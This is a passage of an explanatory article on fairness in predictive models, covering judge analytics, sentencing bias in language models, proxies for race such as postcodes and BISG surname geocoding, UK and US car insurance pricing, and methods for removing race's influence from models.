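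The same problem affects comparisons between courts. Atlanta and Orlando may have received different kinds of Chinese applicants, so Auerbach and Sobel compare judges only within a court. Another approach is to hold the recorded facts fixed. In 2021, Wang Yuzhong and colleagues trained a separate model on criminal sentences from each Chinese province and gave all the models the same cases. The predicted sentences differed by province. This approach does not remove differences in facts that the files leave out.

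### A score that contains the answer

Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, make a much stronger claim than Zambrano. They analysed nearly 6 million immigration court proceedings and concluded, based on two scores they invented, that asylum depends mostly on the political climate and the judge, not on the merits of the case.

The *consistency score* measures how often a judge agrees with colleagues. Each decision is compared with other judges' decisions in cases with the same nationality, court and five-year period, and the share that match is calculated. A judge's score is the average of these shares over all their cases. The average score in the data was 0.79, but judges granted only 12.9% of all claims, and judges who drew lots at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Where most claims are refused, judges who refuse more often also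 score higher. If colleagues grant 13% of claims, a judge who refuses everyone scores 0.87 and one who accepts everyone scores 0.13. Female judges' lower score (0.77, against 0.80 for male judges) may therefore only reflect that they grant asylum more often.

The *partisanship score* of a decision is the share of similar cases under a different political climate that ended the opposite way. The climate is different if another party held the presidency or had won the state. Suppose judges grant 13% of claims whichever party is in power. Each grant then differs from 87% of decisions in the other climate and scores 0.87, while each denial scores 0.13. Anyone who sees the score can tell what the decision was, even though politics had no effect on it.

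Raman and colleagues then used the scores to predict the same decisions they had calculated them from. They report explaining 58.54% of the variation in outcomes. In the abstract they attribute that figure to both scores, but in their list of contributions they attribute it to partisanship alone. The results section shows that it comes from a model with both. Partisanship alone did slightly better, at 59.2%. The consistency score, the one that measures judges, predicted 87.0% of cases correctly on its own, compared with 87.1% for a rule that always predicts denial.

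The researchers acknowledge that the outcome leaks into the scores and that they had no data on the merits. Either limitation is enough to defeat the claim about merits. The study counts two applicants from the same country as similar even if one can document years in prison and the other has no evidence, so it can't show that this difference didn't matter.

Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, are more cautious about such inferences. They applied three common methods to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions: comparing outcomes by recorded features, grouping texts by meaning, and predictive modelling. According to Zambrano's summary, the judge and the date and place of the hearing predicted outcomes better than the legal grounds did. But Barale and colleagues argue that a disparity isn't unfair if it has a legitimate cause, and that statistics alone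 can't show whether it has one.

One of their experiments shows how the choice of cases affects the result. They picked six judges, three who granted asylum unusually often and three who rarely or never did. The model's F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8% on these judges' cases. A rise was likely, because they had chosen the judges for being predictable. They also found that vulnerable applicants went disproportionately to the stricter judges. If so, part of the gap in grant rates between the two groups could reflect differences in their cases, and a simple comparison of the rates can't separate those differences from the judges' strictness.

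### What a seller's accuracy figure is worth

Pre/Dicta, which sells forecasts of rulings on motions, takes an extreme form of the realist view. It says it bases its forecasts on the judge's biography and record and ignores the law and the facts of the dispute. The company has reported accuracy of about 85% for motions to dismiss.

A figure like this means little without a comparison. If judges in the test cases had denied 70% of the motions, a forecaster who always predicted denial would be right 70% of the time. Zambrano notes that always predicting a win for the side that appealed is right in nearly 68% of US Supreme Court cases, because the court tends to take cases it has some reason to overturn. A widely cited 2017 model by Daniel Katz and colleagues reached 70%. A buyer would also want to know whether Pre/Dicta made its forecasts before the rulings, and whether they beat a simple model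 based on the type of motion and the court's past rate of dismissal.

High accuracy can also be a sign that the text given to a model reveals the outcome. Two studies of France's highest civil and criminal court reported accuracy of 97% or more. Zambrano points out that this court introduces the appellant's argument with one phrase when it rejects an appeal and another when it allows one. A model given the judgment can use that phrase to identify the result without predicting it. Kapoor and colleagues list predicting court decisions among the legal uses of AI that are inaccurate, hard to evaluate and prone to common errors in machine learning.

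None of this shows that Pre/Dicta's forecasts are bad. A lawyer can easily check them by writing down the forecast for each new motion and comparing it with the ruling.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model trained on many judgments may have learned the habits of the judges who wrote them. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts that should make no difference affect the sentences such models give. The study used 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 characteristics, including the judge's age, where the crime happened and whether the court had broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time and asked for a sentence. The characteristics had 161 possible values in total, which made 177,100 versions of the cases. The researchers left out combinations where Chinese law makes the fact relevant, such as the defendant's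 occupation in a bribery case.

Sixteen models took part, and three measures summarise the results for the 15 that the team ran with randomness at its lowest setting:

- *Inconsistency* is the share of documents in which the sentence changes when the irrelevant fact does. It averaged roughly one in six. Some of this is noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently twice.
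- *Bias* means that the changes lean in one direction, such as longer sentences for poorer defendants. The researchers compared versions of the same document and counted the statistically significant effects. In 14 models there were more than chance would explain.
- *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. It also appeared in 14 models.

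The last two can differ. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both groups, since it is off by 50 months each time.

The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. The judge's characteristics and the level of the court were among the more influential procedural facts. Higher courts usually hear more serious crimes, so a model may have learned to associate those courts with longer sentences.

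Finding significant effects in 14 of 15 models doesn't show how many months they add to or take off a defendant's sentence, because a test with about 1,100 documents for each characteristic can detect quite small shifts. But the models' overall errors were large. Their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average and tended to be much too harsh.

The models that came closest to the real sentences also tended to show more bias, as one would expect if the real sentences contain bias. Hu and colleagues found that the models often repeated patterns already documented in courts, such as lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people with rural household registration in China. As with the Malaysian sentencing system, copying those patterns is appropriate when forecasting a sentence but not when deciding one, so training a model to match past sentences more closely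 could make it a worse judge. Past judgments may not be the only source of bias, since sexual orientation rarely appears in Chinese judgments but still affected some models' sentences.

Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized and lacked extended reasoning. All date from 2025 or earlier, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026. Within the sample, newer and larger models were not less biased, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek showed no clear improvement. These results are a reason to test current models before relying on them, but they are not evidence of how current models would perform.

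### Should anyone be allowed to profile judges?

One argument for publishing forecasts of individual judges is accountability. If the result of an asylum claim depends on which judge is randomly assigned to it, the public has an interest in knowing that, and the courts could use the same figures to decide who needs training or supervision, as Raman and colleagues propose. A lawyer who has appeared before a judge for twenty years can already make a fair guess at the ruling, and publication would also help newcomers and people without a lawyer do so.

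Critics worry about judge shopping, in which a party chooses where or when to bring a case to get a favourable judge. Random assignment limits this but doesn't prevent it. Auerbach and Sobel note that people facing removal usually learn who their judge is before the first hearing, and some may decide whether to apply for asylum on that basis. This would also distort later statistics. If people with weak claims apply only before lenient judges, those judges will see weaker cases, so their grant rates will make them look stricter than they are.

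Published figures can also put pressure on judges, including some who have done nothing unusual. In New York, one judge's grant rate was at least 22 percentage points below the court's average, but the judge looked less unusual once Auerbach and Sobel accounted for the cases. A ranking based on raw rates would have singled that judge out unfairly. If judges responded by moving their grant rates towards the average, they would agree more often but not necessarily decide more cases correctly.

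Since March 2019, France has banned reusing the names of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they work. Zambrano reports that the penalty can reach five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban the same month. It reasoned that lawmakers wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges, or to strategic choices of court that would interfere with the working of justice. It also held that the ban did not create an unjustified distinction between litigants.

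The Council's concerns are reasonable, but the ban goes further than they require. It covers researchers looking for arbitrary decisions as well as companies selling tactical advice, and it leaves experienced local lawyers with the knowledge they have always had. Research is still possible in a limited form. Zambrano replaced each judge's name with a seven-letter French word and kept the real names apart from the outcomes. The public can therefore learn that custody judges differ, but a parent can't find out whether their own judge is among those who differ most. The ban concerns names, so it doesn't expressly stop anyone from comparing courts. In a small court where one judge hears most of the family cases, a forecast for the court may be nearly the same as a forecast for the judge.

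## How do other variables stand in for race when race is left out?

Other inputs can stand in for race, much as a small court can stand in for its judge. When a developer removes race from a model, training can change the weight on any remaining input that differs between racial groups, because this makes the predictions more accurate. This can happen without anyone intending it.

### Omitted-variable bias

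Statisticians call this change in weight *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose that a person's risk is

a + b1 × neighbourhood + b2 × race,

where neighbourhood is 1 for people in North and 0 for people in South, and race is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. A race-blind model can only compare the average risk in the two neighbourhoods. If d is group B's share of the population in North minus its share in South, the difference between the averages is

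b1 + b2 × d,

and this becomes the model's weight on neighbourhood. With b1 = 0.02, b2 = 0.10 and d = 0.6, the weight is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Three quarters of it is borrowed from race.

To see how this affects individuals, suppose that members of group A in South have a 10% risk, and that group B makes up 80% of North and 20% of South.

| | True risk | Race-blind score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, South | 10% | 12% |
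| Group B, South | 20% | 12% |
| Group A, North | 12% | 20% |
| Group B, North | 22% | 20% |

The race-blind score is right on average in both neighbourhoods, but it is 8 points too high for group A in North and 8 points too low for group B in South. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, group B's average score is 4.8 points above group A's, compared with a true gap of 11.2 points. If neighbourhood had kept its own weight of 0.02, the gap in scores would be only 1.2 points. So leaving out race narrows the gap, but most of what remains comes from race.

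In a model with more inputs, d is the difference in racial make-up between neighbourhoods among people who match on all the other inputs. Income, schooling and employment can also each take on some of the weight that race would have had. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each one's share may be so small that none looks suspicious.

A gap in average scores between racial groups does not by itself show that other variables are standing in for race. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, trained a race-blind model to predict rearrest among 5,278 people in a Florida county. Its average estimated chance of rearrest was 54.3% for Black people and 43.8% for White people, and their analysis linked the gap to people's prior offences, not to how long they had been held. Prior offences might predict rearrest as strongly among people of the same race as across the whole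 sample, in which case they would not be standing in for race. One way to check is to add race to the model and see whether the weight on prior offences changes.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so anyone checking their decisions for discrimination usually has to estimate it. The most common method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has used in its lending work. Researchers also use it outside lending. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applies it to voters in Los Angeles, because California does not record race when people register.

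BISG combines two sets of census figures using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races.

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to a racial group, and P(area | race) is the share of the group's national population who live in the area. In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. A woman with that surname lives in an area that, for every 100,000 members of each group nationally, is home to 1 White, 8 Black and 2 Hispanic Americans. The products are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.35 × 8 = 2.80 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, which add up to 3.50. The probability that she is Black is therefore 2.80 ÷ 3.50, or 80%, compared with 35% from her surname alone.

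If she moves to an area that is home to 6 of every 100,000 White Americans and 1 of every 100,000 members of each other group, the estimate drops to about 9%. This is one way the method goes wrong. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative, cites research by Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber showing that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White.

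The formula also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated, as Greengard and Gelman (2023) explain in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. That is doubtful for a category such as "Asian", because Indian and Chinese Americans have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman also found that BISG's estimates for small groups were consistently poor in relative terms. Part of the problem is that the census often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its files, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

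Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, tested BISG on business owners who had stated their race in pandemic loan records. The sample of 200,000 had roughly the racial make-up of the United States, and Li labeled each person with the most likely race according to BISG.

| Self-reported group | Share of the group that BISG identified | Share of the labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 90% |
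| Black | 68% | 69% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 91% |
| White | 93% | 88% |

These figures cover only people for whom BISG could make an estimate, and they imply that about 14% of all labels were wrong. *STRATA* reports a similar error rate, 15.1%, for Florida voters. Labelling everyone White would have been wrong for about 40% of Li's sample. Black Americans are the hardest group to identify because many share surnames with White Americans. Their first names are more distinctive. When Li applied a neural network to full names and combined its estimates with location, this method identified 85% of Black people, but a third of its "Black" labels were still wrong. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a simpler extension of BISG that adds first names to the formula.

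These errors can make an audit understate a price gap. Suppose that Black borrowers pay $100 a year more than everyone else, and that 31% of the people labelled Black are not Black. If the errors are unrelated to price, people labelled Black will pay on average only $69 more than people who aren't Black. The measured gap will be smaller still, because the comparison group includes some mislabelled Black borrowers.

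BISG does show, though, how much ordinary data can reveal about race. It uses only two facts about a person, neither of them race, while a lender's model may use hundreds. But the lender's model is trained to predict repayment, so it will pick up information about race only as far as that information improves the prediction.

### Race in scans and dialect

Removing race from an image or a piece of writing is harder than deleting a column from a table. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that image models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other medical scans, which doctors can't do. Differences in body mass index and disease explained little of this ability.

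That finding shows what a model can recover, but not what it uses to make a diagnosis. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls the first *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from an input, and the second *proxy use*, the extent to which the input affects the prediction. In the paper's example, a model could probably predict skin colour from a collection of photographs of faces, but it doesn't follow that every face recognition system trained on them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

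There is evidence that language models can use dialect as a proxy for race and that they do. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical situations, based on dialect alone. In 2025 Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued that general-purpose language models can't be blind to race in the way a simple risk score can, partly because the models can infer people's group from their writing. In 2026 Kritee Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias increases when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side. An employer who asks a model to choose between two cover letters sets up this kind of comparison.

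### What counts as a proxy?

Everyone agrees that a proxy carries information about a protected characteristic, but definitions differ on what else is required. Weerts and colleagues compare several of them.

The broadest definition counts any variable correlated with race as a proxy for it. A stricter definition, which Sharma takes from work by Federal Reserve economists, also requires that the variable predict the outcome only through its link with race. In a health insurance example from Weerts and colleagues, an insurer might predict medical costs from membership of a patient support group for Huntington's disease, which is caused by a genetic mutation. Among people who all have the mutation, membership would presumably do little to help predict costs.

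Niki Kilbertus and colleagues give a third, causal definition, in which a proxy must be something that the protected characteristic helps to cause. The fourth definition depends on motive. In *redlining*, companies refused services to residents of neighbourhoods that they considered risky because of the residents' race or ethnicity. The companies used location to target people by race, and American lawyers originally applied the term "proxy discrimination" to deliberate practices like this.

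The definitions give different answers for three common predictors, each of which is related to race and also bears on the outcome.

| Definition of a proxy | Income, for loan repayment | Postcode, for car insurance claims | Prior arrests, for rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive only through race | No | No | No |
| Brought about by race | Yes, if employers discriminate | Yes, if landlords or lenders discriminate | Yes, if police discriminate |
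| Chosen to reach race | Depends on the lender | Depends on the insurer | Depends on the agency |

Correlation with race is too broad to be much use as an objection to a variable, because most facts about people's lives differ somewhat between racial groups. The requirement that a variable predict only through race is too narrow. A higher income makes a loan easier to repay whatever the borrower's race, so income is not a proxy on this definition, however much extra weight it gets from its correlation with race. In the example of North and South, neighbourhood would not count either, because its own weight is 0.02 rather than zero. Sharma adds that whether a variable is a proxy can change with the outcome being predicted, so a lender would have to classify the same variable again for every model.

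The causal definition depends on history that is often unknown. It may also exclude surname, one of the best proxies, because a child's race and surname both come from the family, so race doesn't cause the surname. Some critics also reject treating race as a single cause that one could change while holding the rest of a person's life fixed. The definition based on motive fits redlining well, but it doesn't cover a model that finds the same pattern without anyone looking for it.

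It is better to treat being a proxy as a matter of degree, measured by the share of a variable's predictive power that comes from the information it carries about race. In the example, that share is three-quarters for neighbourhood. A lender could estimate it for income by comparing income's weight in models with and without race. An insurer could do the same for postcode in models that predict claims, if it knew its customers' ethnicity.

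Comparing a variable's weight with and without race in the model can fail to reveal label bias. For example, if the police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same offences, that group's past and future arrests are both inflated. Past arrests may then predict future arrests well in each group, and adding race to the model may hardly change the weight on past arrests, even though the arrest record is biased.

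### Measuring proxy capacity

In a November 2026 paper, Sharma proposes a test that measures only how strongly an input reveals group membership, without using the outcome. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

The test divides an input into values or ranges, such as tenths of the income distribution, and finds the one where the group's share is highest. It flags the input if that share reaches a threshold

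T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the user requires. B is the number of times more common the value must be among members of the group than among everyone else. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, B = 19 gives a threshold of 3.8 ÷ 4.6, or 82.6%. A fixed threshold of 95% would treat groups unequally. It would require B to be about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of the population, but less than 5 for one that makes up 80%.

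Sharma looks for the most revealing value because averages can hide it. In one simulation, the group made up 20% of 10,000 people but was heavily concentrated in one tenth of an input's values. The test estimated that the group made up 86% of the people with those values, which was above the threshold. The ordinary correlation between the input and the group was only 0.02, and the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

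The test gave mostly sensible results on a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. It flagged "husband" as a proxy for being a man, "wife" for being a woman, and birth in Haiti for being Black; 96% of the people born there were Black. *Mutual information*, an average measure of how much information one variable gives about another, was less helpful. It linked being Asian more strongly to birth in the United States than to birth in China, because most people in the data were born in the United States and only 1% of those US-born people were Asian.

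But a value can be flagged even if it is a poor guide to an individual's race. Birth in the Dominican Republic was flagged as revealing the census group "Other", although only 20% of the people born there belonged to that group. "Other" made up just 0.8% of the data overall, so 20% was a large increase.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of B. In Californian data from 2018, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the group "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone. Education counted as a proxy at B = 3 but would have passed easily at B = 19. Education also helped to predict income, since removing it lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma also proposes a way to adjust such inputs instead of removing them. The test doesn't determine which B is right. To help choose it, Sharma suggests using already accepted inputs as reference points, such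 as credit scores, which lenders use and which differ between racial groups.

The test covers only *simple proxies*, which are single inputs. Weerts and colleagues use the term *complex proxy* for a set of inputs that together reveal a characteristic. They imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone doesn't show that someone is a man, because many girls have attended since then, but attendance and being above a certain age together do.

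Several weak inputs can also reveal a person's racial group when they are combined. Suppose that a group makes up 20% of the population, and that each of three facts is four times as common among its members as among other people. The odds that a random person belongs to the group are 1 to 4. If one of the facts is true of that person, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%, which is far below the 82.6% threshold. If the facts are unrelated within each group, all three together multiply the original odds by 64, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Each input passes the threshold test on its own, but a model that has all three can still identify many members of the group. BISG works on the same principle.

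Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends also checking the model's results for different groups. The test is also unreliable for location variables such as postcodes if the lender has estimated its customers' race with BISG, because BISG uses their addresses.

### Postcodes and car insurance

British car insurers, for example, don't collect data on ethnicity but do charge different prices in different places. In 2022 Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, collected quotes as a mystery shopper and warned of an "ethnicity penalty" of £280. Its report, *Discriminatory pricing*, found that average prices were higher in areas with large communities of colour. In 2024 the charity put the penalty at £307 a year, using data on 20,495 people who had sought debt advice. That figure is adjusted for gender, age, income and disability, but not for location or claims.

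Insurers replied that ethnicity plays no part in their prices. The Association of British Insurers said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same premium if all other factors were equal (The Independent, *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*). Direct Line made the same point (Insurance Post, *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*), and insurers also said that an area's claims history was a key factor in prices there.

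The first part of this reply is probably true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The race-blind score in the North and South example also treats neighbours alike, and that is why group A in North is given a weight that comes from group B. If the same thing happens in car insurance, White drivers in ethnically diverse areas also pay the penalty. The defence based on claims history is more relevant, and it can be tested.

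The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, published such a test in December 2025. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. They matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of its local area, typically home to 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then compared premiums after accounting for insurers' expected claims costs, the driver's age, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy and the firm.

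| Place | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The last column compares each place with a hypothetical area whose residents are all White. In Luton, the difference was almost £300 before the adjustments and £28 after them. Graeme Reynolds, a director at the regulator, wrote that motoring convictions or insurers' overheads might explain the remaining difference, but that the regulator doesn't know whether they do and probably can't find out.

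The study makes it unlikely that insurers simply add a large charge in diverse areas on top of expected claims. It provides less evidence about the expected claims, which come from the insurers' own models. If those models overestimated claims in diverse areas, adjusting for expected claims would hide the error. The researchers therefore compared expected with actual claims and found that the average difference was broadly constant across most areas, rising slightly in the most diverse tenth. This is reassuring, but they couldn't repeat the main analysis with actual claims because more than half of those figures were missing or zero.

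Even if the estimates were accurate for every area, postcode could still be partly standing in for ethnicity. The race-blind score for North and South was also accurate for each neighbourhood as a whole. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the claims of drivers of different ethnicities who live in the same area and are otherwise alike. If their claims don't differ, b2 is zero and postcode is only correlated with ethnicity. Drivers in diverse areas would then pay more because of theft, traffic and other things that raise claims there. That seems plausible, since people from ethnic minorities are more likely to live in cities, but the insurers' data can't confirm it.

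Deprivation may also play a part. A University of Bristol study, described in Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025), collected more than 1,000 quotes for the same 40-year-old woman and the same hatchback, changing only where she lived. It found that quotes were 15–20% higher in more deprived areas.

American evidence points to a larger unexplained difference. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois and found that people in minority ZIP codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than people in White ZIP codes with comparable risk. They also tested for proxies by calculating weights with and without race and measuring the change, following the formula for omitted-variable bias. The usual statistical test flagged none of the insurers, but they argue that it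 is invalid here because it treats the two calculations as independent when both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty in the change. After they corrected for this, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16. Because their data describe ZIP codes rather than individual customers, they present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

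Citizens Advice now accepts that risk largely explains the British price differences. In a July 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, summarised by Beyond the Vote, it regretted that nobody had followed the research with help for people who face high premiums. It also worried that AI and more personalised pricing would widen the differences. Data on how each customer drives could let insurers put less weight on postcode, but it would also give them many more inputs that might together reveal a customer's ethnicity.

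## Can a model be stopped from using stand-ins for race?

In a simple model with good data, a developer can stop other inputs from standing in for race. But the methods that do this best need people's race during training, and they make predictions less accurate if the racial difference in risk is real.

### Deleting every correlated input

The most obvious method is to delete race and every input correlated with it. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call this the "excluding-inputs" algorithm. They see it as the logical conclusion of the usual legal objections to proxies, but they doubt it can work. Using records from New York City's courts, they checked eleven inputs of the kind that pretrial risk scores use, such as age, past convictions, past missed court dates and the current charge. All eleven were correlated with race, so the method would have left no inputs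 to predict with.

That is a strict test, because in a sample of more than 260,000 cases even a very weak correlation is statistically significant. A developer could keep the inputs with the weakest links to race, but some of the most useful inputs have strong links, such as past missed court dates, which averaged 1.9 for Black men and 0.9 for White men.

Deleting an input also removes the information it carries beyond race. In the North and South example, people in North have a risk 2 percentage points higher than people of the same race in South. A model without race or neighbourhood would score everyone at 16% and miss that difference.

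### Training with race and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed keeping the correlated inputs and correcting their weights. Their method has two steps:

1. Train the model on all the inputs, including race. Each of the other inputs then gets the weight that it has among people of the same race.
2. Score everyone with race set to the same value, the population average. If group B makes up half of the population, this value is 0.5 for everybody.

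For North and South, the trained model starts at 10%, adds 2 points for living in North and adds 10 points for belonging to group B. With race set to 0.5 for everyone, people in South score 15% and people in North 17%, compared with 12% and 20% under the race-blind model. Both models ignore a person's own race when scoring, but the corrected one narrows the gap between North and South from 8 points to 2, removing the 6 points that came from using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

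Pope and Sydnor present the method as more accurate than banning contentious inputs such as postcodes and credit scores. It is usually less accurate than a race-blind model that keeps those inputs, because it removes the extra weight they gain by standing in for race, and that weight helps to predict the outcome.

Yang and Dobbie applied the method to criminal justice, where they call it the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm. Pope and Sydnor had sorted inputs into acceptable, unacceptable and contentious, but Yang and Dobbie correct every input correlated with race, because even one that seems acceptable may be strongly linked to it.

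They also propose a "minorities-as-whites" algorithm, which trains the model only on White people's records and then applies it to everyone. Nothing in the training data can stand in for race, because everyone in it is White. This algorithm and averaging give an input the same weight if it predicts equally well in both groups. Otherwise, averaging blends the two groups' weights, while White-only training uses the weight for White people.

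Yang and Dobbie illustrate both with an invented group of 50 Black and 50 White defendants. In this group, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the White defendants have a criminal record. The models predict who will miss court.

| Model | Points added for a record | Average score, White | Average score, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-aware | 54.1 | 20% | 80% |
| Race-blind | 70.7 | 32% | 67% |
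| Race averaged out | 54.1 | 37% | 64% |
| Trained on White people only | 66.6 | 20% | 53% |

A 27-point gap remains after averaging, because more of the Black defendants have a record and a record predicts missed court dates within each group. Yang and Dobbie consider this gap acceptable. White-only training lowers the Black average further, but its scores are too low overall, predicting that about 37 of the 100 defendants will miss court when 50 will.

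One argument for training a model only on White people's data is that biased policing may have made Black people's records unreliable. But the model still has to score Black people from those records, and Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that neither algorithm solves the problem of mismeasured inputs.

### What the corrections did in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested both algorithms on 264,379 New York cases from November 2008 to November 2013. The defendants were Black and White men whom judges had released before trial, and the outcome was whether they missed court.

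The researchers conclude that nearly all common pretrial tools contain proxy effects, but they didn't rerun any of those tools. They built an imitation of one, Arnold Ventures' Public Safety Assessment, using the closest inputs they had. The imitation includes the average income of the county where the arrest took place, although the real tool leaves out neighbourhood and socioeconomic status. For other tools, they relied on a survey showing that all of them use criminal history. Their conclusion is plausible, but their evidence is of little use for judging how large the effects are in any particular tool.

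In the imitation, the effects were mostly small. Black men were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than White men with the same inputs. Leaving race out of the model changed the other weights as follows, in percentage points of risk:

| Input | Weight with race in the model | Weight without race | Share borrowed from race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 | 11% |
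| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 | 13% |
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 | −2.8 | 7% |
| One more past missed court date | +2.4 | +2.4 | Under 5% |

White men were three times as likely as Black men to face a drink-driving charge (12% against 4%), so in a model without race, the charge is partly a stand-in for being White. Past missed court dates also differed a great deal between the groups, but they stood in for race very little, because most of their weight in the model comes from predicting future missed dates within each group.

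The researchers then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores under each model. Black men made up 76% of the whole sample.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race-aware | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race-blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on White men only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Most of the change comes from leaving race out. Averaging adds less than a percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this addition would mean about 3,500 more Black men released citywide over the five years, and 76 more failures to appear. Because the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer White men would be released. The effect shrinks as courts release more people, and at a release rate of 90%, averaging raised the Black share by 0.05 points. White-only training was less consistent.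 At a release rate of 70%, it led to slightly fewer Black men being released than the race-blind model did.

The corrections reduced accuracy only slightly here because race added little predictive power. The model explained 4.3% of the variation in missed court dates without race and 4.5% with it. Removing race's influence would reduce accuracy more in settings where race is a stronger predictor.

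Whether the loss matters also depends on label bias. If Black and White people with the same inputs reoffend equally often but police rearrest the Black people more often, averaging makes a model worse at predicting arrests but better at ranking people by their actual offending. If the two groups do reoffend at different rates, averaging makes the ranking worse.

### Models that choose their own inputs

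Averaging is harder to apply to machine-learning models. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from Talia Gillis, who tried it with a lasso regression, a method that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others. When it drops race, there is no weight to average out, and the other inputs can still stand in for race.

Yang and Dobbie reply that a developer could first subtract from each input the part that race predicts, then train the model on what is left. But if the developer adjusted new defendants' records the same way, two men with identical records could get different scores because of their race, which the method was supposed to prevent. With the New York averages, two past missed court dates would count as 0.1 above the group average for a Black man and 1.1 above it for a White man. White-only training avoids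 both difficulties because race never enters the model. Yang and Dobbie accept that machine-learning models need more work.

### The discrimination-free price

Actuaries have developed a more general version of averaging. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, set out a formula that they had introduced in an earlier paper. Let x stand for what the insurer may use, such as postcode, and d for the customer's racial group. Write μ(x, d) for the expected cost of claims given both. The two prices are

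race-blind price = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

discrimination-free price = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P(d).

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The race-blind price uses P(d | x), a group's share of customers with the same x, so it rises in postcodes where more customers belong to a high-risk group. The discrimination-free price uses P(d), the group's share of all customers, which is the same everywhere. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the discrimination-free price is the same as Pope and Sydnor's correction, but the formula also covers models in which the effect of race varies with the other inputs.

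Suppose that the risk of a claim is 5% in group A and 15% in group B, wherever people live. Two postcodes have the same number of customers, but group B makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The race-blind model's prices are based on a risk of 13% in the first postcode (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5) and 7% in the second (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5). Each group makes up half of all customers, so the corrected price is based on a risk of 10% in both postcodes (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5).

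| | True risk | Race-blind price | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, postcode that is 80% B | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Group B, postcode that is 80% B | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Group A, postcode that is 20% B | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Group B, postcode that is 20% B | 15% | 7% | 10% |

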